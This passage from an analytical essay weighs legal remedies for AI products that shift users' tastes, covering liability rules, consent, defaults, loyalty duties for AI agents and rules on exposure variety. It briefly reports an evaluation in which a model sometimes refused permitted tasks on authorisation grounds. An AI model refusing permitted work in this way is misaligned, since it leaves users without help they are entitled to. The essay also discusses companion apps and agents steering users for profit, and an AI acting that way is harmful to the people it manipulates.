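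| Property rule | She agrees, at a price she accepts | Bargaining is cheap and both sides know what is at stake |
| Liability rule | It pays a sum that the state sets, whether or not she agrees | Bargaining is too costly, but an outsider can value the harm |
| Inalienability | It can't, even if she agrees | The sale would hurt other people, nobody can price the harm, or the seller can't judge it |

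Calabresi and Melamed's main argument for liability rules is that bargains among many people break down. In their example, a town would pay $10 million for a park on land that its 1,000 owners value at $8 million. The sale may still fail because some owners hold out for a larger share of the gain. If the state sets the price, owners can't block the sale by holding out, and the town gets its park.

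The holdout problem hardly arises with AI products. A company can change one user's tastes without changing another's, so one user's refusal doesn't block the rest, and the company can ask each user's permission with a single button. But Calabresi and Melamed count perfect knowledge among the conditions for costless bargaining, and that condition isn't met here. A regulator with results from large trials may know more than a new user about a product's average effect, though much less about its effect on her. This is the best argument for a liability rule, or for a tax, which works similarly except that the government keeps the money.

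A liability rule also lets the company go ahead without asking. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) calls this an advantage, because whoever values a right most can take it and pay damages, which gives the same result as a successful bargain. This is reasonable for a strip of land but less attractive for a person's affections, especially if the court might set damages by the tastes she has after the change.

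Under a property rule, the timing of the request matters most. The user who gave up Fridays with her friends for a companion app would at first have wanted at least $17 an evening to accept the switch. The company earns only $5 from it, so there would have been no deal. A few months later, she would agree without payment. A company that can choose when to ask will ask late, so a property rule protects her only if the company must get permission before the product has had time to change her preferences.

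### Does earlier consent bind the later person?

If the company had offered her $20 an evening before she started, she would have gained $3 by her old tastes and $21 by her new ones, so she would have had no grounds to complain either before or after her tastes changed. The case is harder when a user knew the risk, agreed, and now dislikes what she has become.

A user's consent to a change in her tastes could protect the company from claims about changes that have already happened, while leaving her free to withdraw it for the future. Similarly, someone who regrets a tattoo usually can't get her money back, but nobody can make her get another. Because withdrawing consent doesn't restore the user's old tastes, the law should set stricter requirements for the initial consent when a change is hard to undo. It could require a waiting period, or a second request after a few weeks away from the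 product.

If a user locks herself out of an app for a year and begs for access after six months, the company has to either enforce her earlier choice or grant her new request. Calabresi and Melamed call such a restriction self-paternalism, and distinguish it from true paternalism, in which other people decide what is good for her. Enforcing the lock respects her own judgement, although a year is a long time to hold someone to it. Opening the lock a day or a week after she asks is a sensible compromise.

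Some rights should be inalienable, meaning that their holders cannot sell them. The law makes a right inalienable because some people would otherwise sell it. Inalienable rights therefore differ from the non-fungible rights that Perrier describes, whose holders would refuse any price.

The case for a rule is clearest for children, because they can't judge what they would give up by selling a right. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from campaign groups, would require companies to design against features likely to cause compulsive use or emotional dependence in minors. For adults, the case is strongest when a company hides its influence, because people can't consent to something they don't know about.

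Harm to third parties can also justify inalienability. Calabresi and Melamed would forbid a sale when the harm to outsiders is so large that no buyer would pay a price that covered it. The evidence that changes in users' tastes hurt their friends is too weak to justify such a ban.

They also warn that a ban on selling something always makes some people richer and others poorer, and that this may be the ban's real purpose. If adults weren't allowed to agree to grow attached to a chatbot, bars and therapists might gain customers, and lonely people who wanted the chatbot would lose it.

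### Limits, defaults and a choice of feed

Other tools leave the decision with users and help them carry it out. Of these, commitment devices have the best evidence, which comes from the time limits in the 2020 social media experiment. A companion app could ask new users how many evenings a week they want to spend on it, and make them wait a few days to raise the number. This would record what users wanted before the app had influenced them, which hardly any product does now.

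Default settings reach people who would never look for such a tool. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation rose from under half to 86%. Many employees also kept the contribution rate and fund the company had picked for them, so the result shows how powerful a default is but gives little evidence of whether people agree with it. A protective default on a chatbot would also be an outside influence on users' habits, though probably a more benign one.

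The evidence for letting users choose their ranking algorithm is less encouraging. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely changed. Political views may be harder to change than tastes in videos. Still, platforms have little reason to advertise a setting that reduces use, and users may not keep the plainer feed if they find it dull.

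### Assistants with a duty of loyalty

Instead of managing all these settings herself, a user could leave them to an assistant that has to take her side. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that companies that build or run AI agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty. Lawyers owe their clients the same duty, which is to put the client's interests ahead of their own. In practice, companies would have to:

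- disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent
- not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially hurt them
- use the data they collect only for the task, unless the user agrees to more
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions

A duty of loyalty avoids much of the difficulty of measuring harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches this duty even if the client loses nothing. Courts can often make a disloyal adviser hand over what they gained, which can be calculated from the adviser's accounts. A court could therefore penalise a company for steering a user's tastes for profit without deciding what those tastes were worth.

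The proposal covers only tasks that a user has delegated, and would start with fields such as health and finance. Someone chatting with a companion app hasn't delegated anything. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues more broadly that an AI system can create the duty through how it presents itself and the trust it cultivates, and that the company that deployed it is responsible. This suits companion apps much better, but companies would find it hard to tell when the duty had begun, and might respond with disclaimers that users ignore.

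A bill in the US Senate would give users a right to a loyal agent. The *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), first published as a discussion draft, would let anyone on a large online platform appoint an agent to manage their purchases, posts and account settings there. Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. Providers of these agents would have to avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and couldn't use people's data for advertising or behavioural profiling. Users couldn't waive these duties, so the protections would be inalienable in Calabresi and Melamed's sense.

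Such an agent could filter a feed using wishes its user wrote down on her first day. However, Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to start trying to influence the agents, so some of the persuasion would shift from users to their agents. According to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, the draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million American customers and relied on privacy and security arrangements that don't exist yet.

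Loyalty is also hard to test. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, an early attempt with 47 scenarios, found that a model sometimes refused permitted tasks on authorisation grounds. Users could rarely enforce the duty themselves. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that people can't see when an agent has steered them and usually lose little each time, so regulators would have to do most of the enforcement.

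Even a perfectly loyal agent has to know which of its user's wishes to serve. If the app's user tells her agent to keep her Fridays free for the app, an agent that follows her instructions will do so. She would then learn nothing new about evenings with her friends, and might go on underrating those evenings.

### The mix of experiences

People learn what they like from what they try, and companies often decide what they try. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. After each experience she compares her enjoyment with what she expected, and adjusts:

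new estimate = old estimate + weight × surprise

The weights depend on which things she has experienced together, because when two things always occur together, it is hard to tell which one caused a surprise.

Suppose jazz and pop are each worth 10 to a listener, but some unlucky evenings have led her to believe jazz is worth 9 and pop 12. She has heard each genre once on its own and both together three times. The table shows how her estimates would change after one more session, ignoring random variation in her mood.

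| What the service plays next | Surprise | Jazz estimate | Pop estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two jazz songs and one pop song | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| One of each | −1 | 8.89 | 11.89 |
| Pop alone | −2 | 9.55 | 11.27 |

She learns nothing from the first playlist, because her two mistakes cancel out (she expects 30 and gets 30). After the familiar pair, she blames both genres for a disappointment that came from pop, so her estimate of jazz becomes less accurate. Listening to pop alone improves both estimates, because she finds that she had overrated pop and infers that jazz deserved more of the credit for the evenings when she heard both.

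A company needs to know her mistakes to design the first playlist. But Della Lena and colleagues prove that it can slow her learning without knowing anything about her tastes, by repeating the combinations she has already had most often. Breaking up those combinations speeds learning. They compare the repetition to lists such as Netflix's "Top 10" and the breaking up to Spotify's "Discover Weekly".

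They argue for regulating exposure because a price limit would not change which genre the company sells. Suppose a monopolist sells the listener one genre at whatever she believes it is worth, and a session costs $5 to supply for jazz and $5.50 for pop. It sells her pop for $12 and makes $6.50, while she loses $2, so their combined gain is $4.50. If she knew her own tastes, it would sell her jazz for $10, and the combined gain would be $5. A price limit of $10 would return the $2 to her, but the company would still sell pop, because it would make $4.50 on pop and only $4 on jazz at the $9 she would pay. The limit would move money between them, but the 50 cents of waste would remain until she heard a better mix.

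This is a good argument for rules on variety, which wouldn't require a regulator to know what anybody likes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) offers some evidence of the problem, citing research in which recommender systems made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied. But Della Lena and colleagues only illustrate their model with box-office figures for 680 films, and don't test it on listeners or viewers. They say the exercise isn't meant as evidence of cause and effect.

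Companies sometimes have their own reasons to offer variety. In the model, a monopolist that expects customers to be pleasantly surprised will break up familiar combinations even if no rule requires it. A rule is useful mainly when the company expects customers to be disappointed.

The larger limitation is that the model assumes true tastes never change. This gives a regulator a fixed standard, but it means the model covers learning and leaves out preference change as defined here. If months of pop would make the listener love pop, more variety might help her discover her tastes or might change them, and her later choices wouldn't show which had happened.

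### Tastes that people are glad to have

All these measures can prevent changes that people would have welcomed. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They criticise a cautious rule from earlier work on AI that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of tastes involved. This rule would block the companion app, but it would also block a first trip to the opera for someone who expects to hate it.

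Kanwal and Tran propose several tests instead. One is whether the person, looking back, endorses what happened. The opera-goer would pass, but so would the app's user, who is $1 an evening better off when judged by her new tastes. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine this test with others, including limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs. That seems right, though somebody still has to set the limits.

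Being too cautious can cost a lot. Suppose a feature changes the tastes of 100 people. Eighty are later glad and gain $10 each, while 20 regret it and lose $30 each.

| Policy | Who ends up with the feature | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody | $0 |
| Off by default | 10 of the 80 | $100 |
| On by default | All 100 | $200 |
| On by default, with an easy way out | The 80, and 10 of the 20 | $500 |

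The protective default does badly here because people don't seek out a taste they have never had. It would do better if more people came to regret the feature, or if the people who regretted it found it hard to stop using it. If 50 people were glad of the feature and 50 regretted it, leaving it on for everyone would lose $1,000, and even a ban would be better than that.

The objection about paternalism is therefore weakest for features that few users would defend afterwards, such as a chatbot's pleading, and strongest for warmth, which many people want. It is also weaker against a time limit that a user sets for herself than against a cap that a regulator sets for everyone. Companies could ask users a year later whether they would undo the change in their preferences, although users might report little regret just because their preferences had changed.
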